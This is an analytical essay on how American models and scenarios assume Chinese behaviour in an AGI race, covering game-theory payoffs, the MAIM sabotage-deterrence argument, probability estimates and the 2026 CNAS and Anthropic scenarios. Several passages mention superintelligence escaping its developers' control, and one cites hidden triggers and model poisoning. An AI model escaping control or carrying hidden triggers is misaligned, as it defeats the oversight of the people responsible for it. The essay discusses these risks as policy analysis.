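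China's payoffs in the model do not come from Chinese evidence, so they would fail the test for projection. But Abraham and colleagues state this assumption openly and say that different payoffs, different perceptions or private information could change the result. They argue that both governments will race if both judge that the benefits of coming first outweigh the risks. This claim about incentives applies to Beijing only if Chinese leaders actually make that judgement. In its newsletter, RAND wrote that each country might race out of fear that "slowing down could hand the other a decisive edge". Readers could easily mistake this assumed fear for a description of Chinese thinking.

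### What changes if China's preferences differ

Abraham and colleagues' formulas can be used to solve the game for unequal countries, though they do not do this themselves. Suppose the United States keeps the numbers above, with c at 5, while China is nearly as happy to come second and values B at 90. China's gain from racing alone falls to 2, which is less than c, so it would hold back if the United States did. But the United States races regardless, so China bears c either way and still gains 2 by joining in. Both countries race, as before.

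The result is the same if China values winning as much as America does but fears catastrophe more (c = 20). A cautious Beijing would race if America raced, and an observer in Washington could wrongly conclude that Beijing had wanted to race all along.

If both countries see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, restraint becomes stable only if both come to prefer mutual restraint to racing while the other holds back. If China already has that preference, only the United States needs to change its view, provided that each trusts the other to hold back. An American who wrongly assumed that the two countries had identical preferences would expect China to exploit any restraint and would miss this opportunity. An American could also make the opposite mistake and underestimate China's desire to race, since China could be the keener of the two.

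Larger differences change the outcome. Abraham and colleagues mention a second-mover advantage, where the country that comes second benefits so much from the leader's work that B exceeds A. China would then let the Americans race. It might do the same if racing caused it losses elsewhere, which the model leaves out. In the example where China values second place at 90, any such loss above 2 would keep it at the baseline pace while the United States accelerated. Such losses are plausible, because China is short of computing power and a crash programme would take chips away from companies that are using AI in industry.

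Beliefs about timing matter as well. In another version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it through repeated rounds until AGI arrives, with a probability p that any given round passes without it. They also earn returns on ordinary AI progress along the way. Let C be a country's return when both keep to baseline and F its return when it alone accelerates. Mutual restraint is stable if

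C − F > ((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

With the original numbers and c at 5, the last bracket equals 7. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, ordinary returns from restraint must exceed those from racing alone by more than 7. If the chance is one in ten, a margin of about 0.8 is enough. A government that thinks AGI is remote would therefore need only a small advantage from restraint to hold back, while one that expects AGI next year might race even with the same payoffs. Washington and Beijing could be playing different games simply because they disagree about when AGI will arrive.

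China may also gain more from ordinary progress. Abraham and colleagues note, as JPMorganChase does, that China may care more about spreading AI than about building the most advanced models. For this they cite two Western press articles, one presenting the views of Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister. These are weak evidence for how Chinese leaders would weigh ordinary progress against coming first.

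### Sabotage, war games and future worlds

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage. It also begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Players in a prisoner's dilemma rank the possible outcomes in the same way by definition, so the payoffs in this opening game assume that Beijing, like Washington, prefers sabotage whatever the other side does. The result is therefore not evidence that China would sabotage an American laboratory.

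Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. In standard game theory, by contrast, patient players can sustain cooperation when they expect to meet again, and Abraham and colleagues use this reasoning to find conditions for lasting restraint. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model, and would support nonproliferation, when he includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or AI that its developers cannot control. In Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues found little concern about loss of control, so this path to cooperation may require persuading Beijing that the danger is real.

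Martin and Kelly (2026) start from more hopeful assumptions in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Abraham and colleagues would agree that restraint can be stable if the shared danger is large enough. Whether Beijing thinks the danger is that large is an empirical question that better modeling won't settle.

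RAND has also written scenarios without payoffs. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight possible futures that differ in how centralised AGI development is and how the United States fares. In "Cold War 2", China becomes more powerful. In "The Corked Bottle", as RAND summarised it, a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt development. These scenarios are useful for considering a range of outcomes but less useful for predicting Chinese decisions, because China could gain power through a deliberate race, fast following or American mistakes.

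Participants in RAND's in-person "Day After AGI" exercises recommend how the US government should respond to an imagined breakthrough. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, "Two Moonshots", their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting edge wanted a more aggressive response, even if this meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. RAND's study of preventive attack treats belief in a lasting edge as a main cause of war, yet people advising the same government on the same scenario disagreed about whether the edge would last. It would be surprising if China's leaders all agreed on that question, or if their view matched Washington's.

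## The claim that China would sabotage an American superintelligence project

RAND's researchers treat an attack on a rival's AI programme as possible but unlikely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats it as the normal reaction of any capable state that sees a rival pulling ahead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a training-data supplier, when the paper came out. The paper argues that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for unilateral AI dominance, and that this prospect deters such bids. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

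The paper is about states in general, but most of the debate has been about China sabotaging an American project. The paper's use of "sabotage" includes missile strikes on data centres, which would really be open preventive attacks. The difference matters because a Chinese leader might approve a cyber operation but refuse a missile strike.

### The argument in four steps

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument in reply to critics. Applied to China, the argument has four steps, and nearly all of them combine a claim about technology with a claim about what Chinese leaders think.

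| Step | Claim about technology | Claim about Chinese minds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China sees an American bid for dominance | Automated research can turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, slowly enough for outsiders to notice | Leaders are watching for this and recognise it |
| China fears for its survival | Superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence or escape control | Leaders believe this and do not trust American assurances |
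| China can disrupt the project cheaply | Data centres are exposed and laboratories are poorly secured | Leaders expect an attack to work |
| China therefore disrupts it, or threatens to | None | Leaders would rather risk retaliation than wait |

The first step depends on fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion. They argue that although the two countries may be only months apart today, one that could do research at machine speed might reach superintelligence before the other caught up. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals a chance to react. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

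In the second step, the leading state uses its superintelligence to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone can respond. Fearon disputes this claim, arguing that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals also have reason to fear the Americans losing control of their own system, which would endanger China even if Washington had no hostile intentions.

The evidence for the third step is mostly physical. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Critics doubt that disruption would be both cheap and effective. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, as he did earlier with two RAND colleagues, that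 neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks cost less, but the victim may recover quickly.

### The evidence about Chinese leaders

Hendrycks and Khoja write much less about Beijing than about data centres. They respond to critics who suggested that governments might lack the foresight to consider drastic measures, arguing that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology, and cyber commands prepare attacks on it, even when little is at stake. They add that many American national security analysts already understand the argument, and write, "We should assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert". Their essay makes no other claim about how people in China think, and it cites no Chinese source for this one. It quotes the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on how automated research might speed up progress,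 but those quotes are evidence of what American executives believe.

The assumption is sensible up to a point. China has capable intelligence services, and it would be foolish to count on them to miss something that American newspapers discuss openly. But equally alert analysts can reach different conclusions, just as participants in RAND's exercises disagreed about whether the first country's edge would last. The argument for MAIM holds only if the analysts who see a threat to the regime are the ones who persuade Xi Jinping.

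Schmidt has since described Chinese priorities in a way that is in tension with the paper. In August 2025, he and Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that China was "far less concerned" with creating AI that could surpass humans (passage reproduced on the blog New Savanna, 2025). A government could fear a rival's superintelligence even if it had no interest in building its own. But if Beijing is less interested because it doubts that superintelligence is near or would be decisive, it should also find an American project less frightening.

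The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University thinks Schmidt's op-ed misses that China has "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI and is investing in several routes at once. These include brain-inspired AI and embodied AI, which learns by interacting with the physical world. A number of leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. An official who agreed with them could take AGI very seriously and still not see a giant American language model as a bid for dominance, because it would seem a less promising route.

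History provides some support for the fourth step. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default, lists three precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. States clearly do sabotage weapons programmes that frighten them. In all three cases, however, the saboteurs were the United States or its partners, so using these cases to predict Beijing's behaviour comes close to literal mirror-imaging. The Allies were also already at war with Germany, and none of the targets could have retaliated on the scale that the United States could against China. Chinese evidence would be more useful, such as an article on striking first in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, or China's own record in crises.

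### Delaney's estimates

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, divides MAIM into three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and estimates the probability of each. Like most critics, he assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
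2. If China expects this, it will act against American AI development and delay it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%, for the whole sequence. The first two alone give 42%. An attack that delayed the Americans by only two months would count as a failure under his second claim, so his figures do not rule out much minor sabotage.

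Delaney counts China as having lost nearly all its power if the Communist Party has fallen or China is no longer a great power. He thinks Chinese leaders will probably come to expect this because a small American lead could grow quickly once AI research is automated, and because Chinese spies could follow the work. A misaligned superintelligence, one whose makers had failed to control its goals, could be just as bad for China as an American victory. The argument depends on the pace of progress, since China may not notice until too late if progress is too fast, and the United States may never get far enough ahead if it is too slow.

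Delaney doubts the first claim mainly because he, like Fearon, expects China's nuclear deterrent to be very hard to disable. Even an exotic attack, such as tiny drones jamming missile launchers, might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. He also thinks that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence. His 70% is therefore partly a forecast that Chinese opinion will change as AI improves. Later he suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should try to make China more concerned about the risks of racing, which would hardly be necessary if Beijing were already as afraid as the argument assumes.

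The second claim covers a wide range of actions. Delaney lists them in ascending order of severity and thinks they become much less likely further down the list:

- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- deniable physical sabotage, for example by hiring American criminals to cut cables
- frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
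- tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
- nuclear explosions high above the United States, to destroy electronics across much of the country

Delaney expects China to act mainly because it could not trust American promises. The United States has sometimes overthrown governments it thought were threatening its core interests, and once it had a decisive advantage, nobody could hold it to an earlier commitment. One possible remedy he mentions is to write into the specifications of American AI systems that they must not help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that Washington would accept such a restriction.

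China also has several reasons to hold back. It might fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by quickly copying American advances. It might never find the right moment, because American companies could add computing power gradually without crossing any obvious line. Missile strikes pose a special problem, because China apparently has no long-range missiles that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear if it launched them at the United States. Delaney concludes that the strategic case for sabotage is strong but that Chinese leaders and institutions might find it hard to begin. He thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

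Delaney's third claim is that a democratic government in Washington would prefer a settlement to a nuclear war, especially if China offered to limit its own AI development too. But American leaders might think Beijing was bluffing, since it has done little after many of its "final warnings", or they might refuse to settle to avoid looking weak.

Delaney says these are personal judgements and gives reasons on both sides. However, he has little specifically Chinese evidence for the two claims about China, and the result is sensitive to them. Someone who gave the first claim a 30% probability and accepted his estimates for the other two would get 11% instead of 25%.

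*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an earlier article by Peter Wildeford and Delaney, puts more weight on the danger of nuclear war. It points out that the US nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy to argue that threats can deter without precise red lines. They observe that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But this example also counts against their argument, because if vague American threats protect the power grid, they might protect data centres as well.

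In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one reader defended MAIM by suggesting that stealing a model's weights is arguably a kind of attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That definition makes some sense, but it would count ordinary espionage as evidence for MAIM. Stealing an American model is very different from wrecking the laboratory, so evidence that China would steal one shouldn't count as evidence that it would commit sabotage.

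### Restraint and resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposed an alternative in RAND's Geopolitics of AGI newsletter in early 2026. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Even where it works well, countries may need years to turn it into usable power, because they still have to validate the discoveries and manufacture the goods. Neither side would then face a single moment when it had to strike or submit. Mazarr is more worried about terrorists using AI and about systems that cause harm on their own, and bombing a rival's data centres would not solve either problem.

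His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and back the promise with transparency and cooperation against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes and on early signs of misuse or loss of control. It would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to cripple by dispersing and protecting data centres, strengthening critical infrastructure and preparing to operate through disruption.

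Mazarr believes that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after a first strike, so neither had good reason to launch one. Under MAIM, both sides would always be ready to strike first, on the basis of ambiguous information. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM also requires countries to observe each other's progress towards superintelligence, which is harder to do reliably than its proponents acknowledge.

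Mazarr pays more attention than Hendrycks and Khoja to what Chinese people reportedly think. He writes that most reports agree that Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual and think that applying AI matters as much as having the best model. This matches what Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai. However, experts do not decide whether China goes to war. Mazarr predicts that leaders on all sides will recognize that progress is gradual and uneven, which will calm any temptation to attack. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, he expects Chinese leaders to see the technology as he does, though he admits that a single dramatic threshold could change their minds.

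Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their reply before Mazarr's essay came out and do not appear to have answered the essay since. They did respond to an earlier critique that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They agree that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but they blame the race to superintelligence and think the danger would exist without MAIM. To make the threats more orderly, they propose that governments discuss their red lines, begin with minor sabotage before attempting anything worse, and eventually allow inspections of data centres.

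The RAND critics had also argued that the threat might not deter anyone, because a country that gives up its superintelligence project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it, and so may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still steer the country away from the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, and force it to spend money on defence. They doubt that any state would press on if it expected a strong response.

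The clearest practical disagreement is about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants to harden and hide them so that no one is tempted to attack them. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that racing in secret behind heavy defences would invite panic, and they want states to avoid protective measures that a rival could see as drastic escalation. If the United States moved its data centres underground, Beijing might see this as a sensible precaution or as the start of a bid for dominance. Neither essay offers Chinese evidence about which reaction is more likely.

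### When sabotage beats waiting

A simple calculation can show how much these beliefs matter. Let q be the probability, in Beijing's view, that the United States will gain a decisive advantage if China does nothing. Let L be China's loss if that happens, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, and C the expected cost of American retaliation. If China waits, its expected loss is q × L. If it attempts sabotage, the advantage may still materialise, and China also bears the cost of retaliation, so its expected loss is q × (1 − s) × L + C. Sabotage is the better choice when

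q × s × L > C.

Suppose L is 100, s is 0.3 and C is 10. These numbers are invented, but a C of 10 could represent a one-in-ten chance of a war as bad for China as American dominance. The table shows three sets of Chinese beliefs about the same American project.

| What Beijing believes | q × s × L | C | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US will probably gain a decisive advantage (q = 0.6) | 18 | 10 | Sabotage |
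| The US probably won't (q = 0.2) | 6 | 10 | Wait |
| The US probably will (q = 0.6), but fast following would recover 70% of the loss | 5.4 | 10 | Wait |

With the original loss of 100, Beijing should choose sabotage once q rises above one third. In the last row the loss is only 30, and waiting is better even if Beijing is certain that the Americans will succeed, because 1 × 0.3 × 30 is 9. Confidence in fast following can therefore make waiting the better choice, however likely American success seems. Delaney's 70% is his own confidence that Chinese leaders will expect disaster if the United States alone gets superintelligence. It can't be used as q, which also depends on how likely those leaders think the United States is to get it alone.

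Fast following does not protect China if an American system escapes control. Suppose Beijing holds the beliefs in the last row and also sees a 20% chance of such an escape, which would bring a loss of 100. If sabotage is as likely to prevent this loss as the loss of 30, its benefit becomes 0.3 × (0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 100), or 11.4, and it is again the better choice. An author can therefore reverse China's decision by assuming that its leaders fear rogue AI.

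The dispute about hardening also depends on Chinese beliefs. If Beijing starts in the second row, and new American defences cut the chance of successful sabotage from 0.3 to 0.2 while q stays at 0.2, the benefit of sabotage falls from 6 to 4, as Mazarr would hope. But if the defences convince Beijing that the Americans are seeking dominance, and q rises to 0.6, the benefit rises from 6 to 12, and the United States would have provoked sabotage despite making it harder.

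The kind of sabotage also matters a lot. A quiet cyber operation might have only a 5% chance of preventing the American advantage, but its expected loss, C, might be just 0.5 if Beijing thinks it can avoid blame. Its benefit in the three cases would be 3, 1 and 0.9, so it would be worth trying in all of them. Low-level cyber operations are therefore a fairly safe assumption in a scenario. Missile strikes are much harder to justify. If Beijing thought they carried a one-in-five chance of the same terrible war, C would be 20, and even the frightened leaders in the first row would wait unless they also thought missiles were much more likely to succeed.

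Anyone who writes a scenario in which China sabotages an American project has therefore assumed values for all four quantities, usually without stating them. The published case for MAIM is most informative about s, because outsiders can study how vulnerable data centres are. Whether China attacks depends just as much on how likely its leaders think an American victory is, what they think they would lose, and how much retaliation they expect. So far, writers on both sides of the debate have mostly supplied those beliefs themselves.

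## China in two scenario sets of 2026, from CNAS and Anthropic

Two publications from 2026 give a fuller picture of China than the case for MAIM does. In August, CNAS released *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific Security Program and a national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without forecasting when it will arrive, and calls his account of the resulting competition "informed speculation". In May, the AI company Anthropic published *2028*, a shorter essay with two scenarios. In one, the United States extends its lead by 2028, and in the other it lets China stay close. The two publications differ most on what Beijing might do if it fell far behind.

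### Whether China is pursuing AGI

Stokes interprets China's approach to AGI through four lenses and thinks they work best together. CNAS describes the approach as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never become one.

Other specialists have given much more definite answers. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes the opposite view, arguing that the government's "AI+" plan of August 2025 tied frontier models to industrial upgrading, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035, and that Beijing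 also sees AGI as a source of international power.

The same policies can support either reading. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* is a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer points to the State Council's 2017 goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The sceptic replies that Beijing was then interested in narrow applications such as facial recognition and self-driving cars.

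Given this disagreement, a mixture is easier to defend than any single answer. It also makes Stokes's China less of a mirror image than most, because he asks what Beijing wants before asking what it would do. But a mixture is harder to use when a scenario needs Xi Jinping to make one decision on one day, because knowing that several attitudes to AGI coexist in China isn't enough to predict which would prevail in a crisis, or whether an American breakthrough would suddenly change the mix.

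### Four phases of competition

Stokes divides the arrival of AGI into four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One country is on the cusp of AGI.
3. One country has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both countries have AGI.

CNAS defines the phases without assuming which country leads, so China could be ahead or behind in the second and third. In the first phase, which resembles late 2026, CNAS expects China's attention to AGI to keep growing. One of its recommendations is to keep American resources and technology from aiding Chinese AI, which implies that Beijing would otherwise keep using them.

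If the United States pulled ahead in the second or third phase, China would be what Stokes calls the "laggard state". Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that such a state could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes adds that such a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He presents sabotage as something a laggard could attempt, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors, in their argument for MAIM, treat it as the normal response.

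If China had AGI alone, it would still have to turn it into power. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the other changes

Each has limits, and AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS also wants Washington to counter "authoritarian digital infrastructure" and offer other countries an alternative, so it evidently expects Beijing to seek influence by exporting its systems. It expects the United States and China to remain rivals that need some coordination, presumably even after both have AGI.

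The phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI emerges gradually or nobody can observe it. Beijing could then believe that the Americans were on the cusp of AGI while Washington thought both countries were still in the first phase. A Chinese leader who planned to act only in the second phase might act too early or not at all.

### Strikes and espionage if China came first

The report became best known for its discussion of American attacks on China. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, described the report as a proposal for strikes. Collins (2026) attributed the demand in his headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, to Stokes.

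Both headlines overstate the report. Its executive summary recommends an exercise to explore when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes does discuss strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese system, including preventive strikes before the system is finished. He wants officials to consider which facilities they would attack, with which weapons, and how likely a general war would be. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes the report as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

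According to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese outlet 蕃新聞, Stokes added at an online event in early September that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to judge whether extreme measures were necessary. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, objected that it would be reckless to risk war between nuclear powers over what a data centre might be used for. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, wrote that Beijing should treat such a strike as a declaration of war.

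Planning for a strike is far from proposing one, but it makes bombing a serious policy option. Stokes endorses theft more strongly, arguing that China's alleged record of stealing American intellectual property would justify stealing Chinese AGI. He admits, though, that American intelligence has for decades not been organised to collect technological secrets. He would have the United States become a fast follower, the role that Western writers usually give to China.

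### Whether Beijing would do the same

Wilkins takes the "laggard state" to be the United States, but the words he quotes don't name a country, and China was behind when Stokes published them. Read literally, they describe the same kinds of sabotage as options for both Beijing and Washington. That is fairer than assuming that only China would attack, but the argument applies to any state in second place, so it isn't evidence that the Chinese leadership would choose sabotage.

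The recommendations are less even-handed. Two of the nine in the executive summary would prepare the United States to intervene against a Chinese project or steal its results. None would protect American laboratories and data centres from Chinese intervention, although the United States is in the lead. A matching exercise would test when and how China might intervene to stop the United States.

The two countries also have different options. American bombers could attempt a conventional strike on a Chinese data centre. China has no obvious equivalent because, as Delaney points out, Americans could mistake its long-range missiles for nuclear ones. Even if leaders in both capitals felt the same about coming second, Beijing would have more reason than Washington to use a cyberattack or an insider.

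RAND has already run an exercise like the one CNAS recommends. In six runs of "Two Moonshots", Predd and colleagues gave participants intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on achieving AGI within 12 months. This is a reasonable way to test American decisions, but it assumes that China is committed to AGI, which Stokes's four lenses leave open. Participants could mistake this assumption for a finding.

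### The Party's aims in Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic gives the Chinese Communist Party the same aims in both scenarios. The Party wants China to become the leading AI power, and it uses AI to strengthen its control at home, its armed forces and its influence abroad. The scenarios differ in how much of this the Party can achieve, which depends mainly on American policy.

In the first scenario, Washington tightens export controls, closes off smuggling and remote access to chips, and disrupts distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and the lead is growing. China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Its AI companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. Beijing has increased its support for the chip industry but has not closed the gap.

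In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Party spreads them quickly through the economy and the armed forces, and this speed may matter more than the models being slightly worse. Chinese military hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure in the United States and most other countries. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, and win customers with cheap models that are good enough. Beijing gains political influence over those markets.

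Anthropic presents much more evidence about China than Hendrycks and Khoja do, and the strongest of it concerns what Chinese organisations have already done. The essay cites:

- state agencies' use of facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance in Xinjiang
- the military's purchases of commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles
- an American prosecution over the diversion to China of servers worth $2.5 billion
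- a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia

Given this record, it is safe to assume in a scenario that China's surveillance, smuggling and military use of AI will continue. The record is weaker evidence of what the Party would risk to win, because Beijing has little to lose from most of these activities.

The essay also uses Chinese testimony, but treats it inconsistently. Executives at leading laboratories worry that a shortage of computing power will leave China further behind, and Anthropic takes this as confirmation that export controls work. When officials and state media call the controls futile, Anthropic suspects them of trying to influence American policy. That suspicion is reasonable, but executives have motives too, since complaining about a shortage can help a company obtain subsidies or permission to import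 chips. On distillation, Anthropic cites a state-owned outlet that supports its argument, despite its suspicion of state media elsewhere.

Anthropic would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the tech industry has used the story of a race with China to promote policies from export controls to reduced regulation. The evidence in Anthropic's essay still has to be judged on its merits.

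### Whether Anthropic's Beijing reacts

In these scenarios, the Party changes its methods but not its aims. When Washington restricts chips, Chinese companies smuggle them or rent them abroad, and when American firms block access to their models, Chinese laboratories open fraudulent accounts. Some evidence supports treating the larger aims as fixed. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its national chip fund and Made in China 2025, its plan for advanced manufacturing, years before the American export controls. China therefore wanted a domestic chip industry before the controls gave it another reason to build one.

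Other Chinese behaviour fits the portrait less well. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) called China's incentives to steal American AI "mixed". Beijing has banned American models and restricted purchases of American chips. Lohn thinks Beijing fears that foreign systems could carry their designers' worldview or contain hidden triggers. He adds that Chinese readers of leaked Anthropic code would have noticed a routine for poisoning models that try to copy the company's product.

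This matters for the second scenario, in which looser American controls help China catch up. Beijing might refuse some of the chips that Washington allowed it to buy, in order to protect its own chipmakers or avoid depending on a rival. It would be responding to American moves, and might give up some progress in AI for the sake of security. Anthropic mentions one Chinese executive who dismissed concerns that imports would slow self-sufficiency, so it knows that people in China disagree about this. Its scenarios don't explore what happens if Beijing acts on those concerns.

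Anthropic's first scenario has a larger gap between American and Chinese AI. American AI is advancing quickly, with growing help from AI that does research, and China expects to fall further behind. RAND's study of preventive attack and the case for MAIM both describe such conditions as dangerous, especially if leaders expect the advantage to last. Anthropic instead predicts that the American advantage will be "a powerful deterrent to aggression". In its scenario, Beijing does not sabotage a laboratory, restrict exports of vital materials or start a crisis over Taiwan.

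Anthropic's essay describes a lead that reinforces itself and a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to secure it. Chinese leaders who read those passages might conclude that they had little time left. Anthropic could reply that it rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and expects a continuing contest with no sudden victory, which should make Chinese leaders less desperate. But the essay gives no reason to think they would prefer this calmer interpretation.

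Anthropic also argues in its essay that engagement on AI safety is most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, because Washington can then offer Beijing incentives to cooperate. A weaker China might have more reason to bargain, but it would also have more reason to fear that the United States would later break the agreement, as Graylin and colleagues' contacts in Shanghai did. Anthropic cites no Chinese evidence that the incentive to bargain would outweigh this fear.

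### Scoring the two portraits

The table scores each portrait on the seven assumptions a scenario has to make about Beijing. "Supported" means Chinese statements, policies or conduct back the answer. "Asserted" means the answer comes from general reasoning or the author's view, and "open" means there is no clear answer. The CNAS column covers the report's executive summary, its introduction and the passages journalists have quoted.

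| Assumption | CNAS | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that AGI is near | Open: AGI is gaining priority, but Beijing's timetable is unclear | Open |
| What is at stake | Asserted: five effects that apply to both countries | Supported: control at home and military strength |
| How far behind China feels | Open | Partly supported: executives fear falling further behind |
| Appetite for risk | Asserted: a laggard might think a cyberattack fairly safe | Asserted: an American lead deters aggression |
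| Options | Asserted: any laggard could attempt sabotage | Supported for smuggling, copying and hacking; silent on preventive attack |
| Who decides | Open | Asserted: the Party directs a single national effort |
| Trust in an agreement | Open: recommends talks | Asserted: American leverage brings cooperation |

Anthropic gives more definite answers, which makes its scenarios easier to check but also more likely to be wrong. On the question of who decides, for example, the essay says that the Party would have had first access if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. Chinese law and politics make that plausible. But in the summer of 2026, laboratory heads and officials appeared to have different information about limits on open models, so the Party's control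 might be slower or less complete than the essay assumes.

If Washington followed Anthropic's advice and the American lead grew to 18 months, Beijing as Anthropic models it would spend more on chips and become easier to bargain with. In Stokes's terms, China would be the laggard, and sabotage would be among its options. Beijing could also negotiate over AI safety while its hackers tried to damage an American training run.

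## What Chinese leaders, officers and scholars have said about AGI

CNAS and Anthropic both leave open whether Chinese leaders believe that AGI is near, and they rely mostly on general reasoning about how much Beijing would risk to avoid losing. People in China, from Xi Jinping to start-up founders, have written a fair amount about AGI, and some have much more authority than others. Officials across the country have to act on a five-year plan or a speech by Xi to the Politburo. Political editors approve the articles in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, but an article there may express only its author's opinion. A founder speaks for one company, and investors are often part of the audience.

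### Two military scholars on striking first

The Chinese text closest to the American scenarios is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), a full-page article in PLA Daily from 21 January 2025 about how AGI would change war. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng both work at the National Defense University, which trains China's most senior commanders and answers to the Central Military Commission. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the military's first large computer wargaming system. The newspaper's readers are mostly serving soldiers and armed police. Its editors check that articles fit the positions of the Party and the military, but a newspaper column carries much less authority than doctrine.

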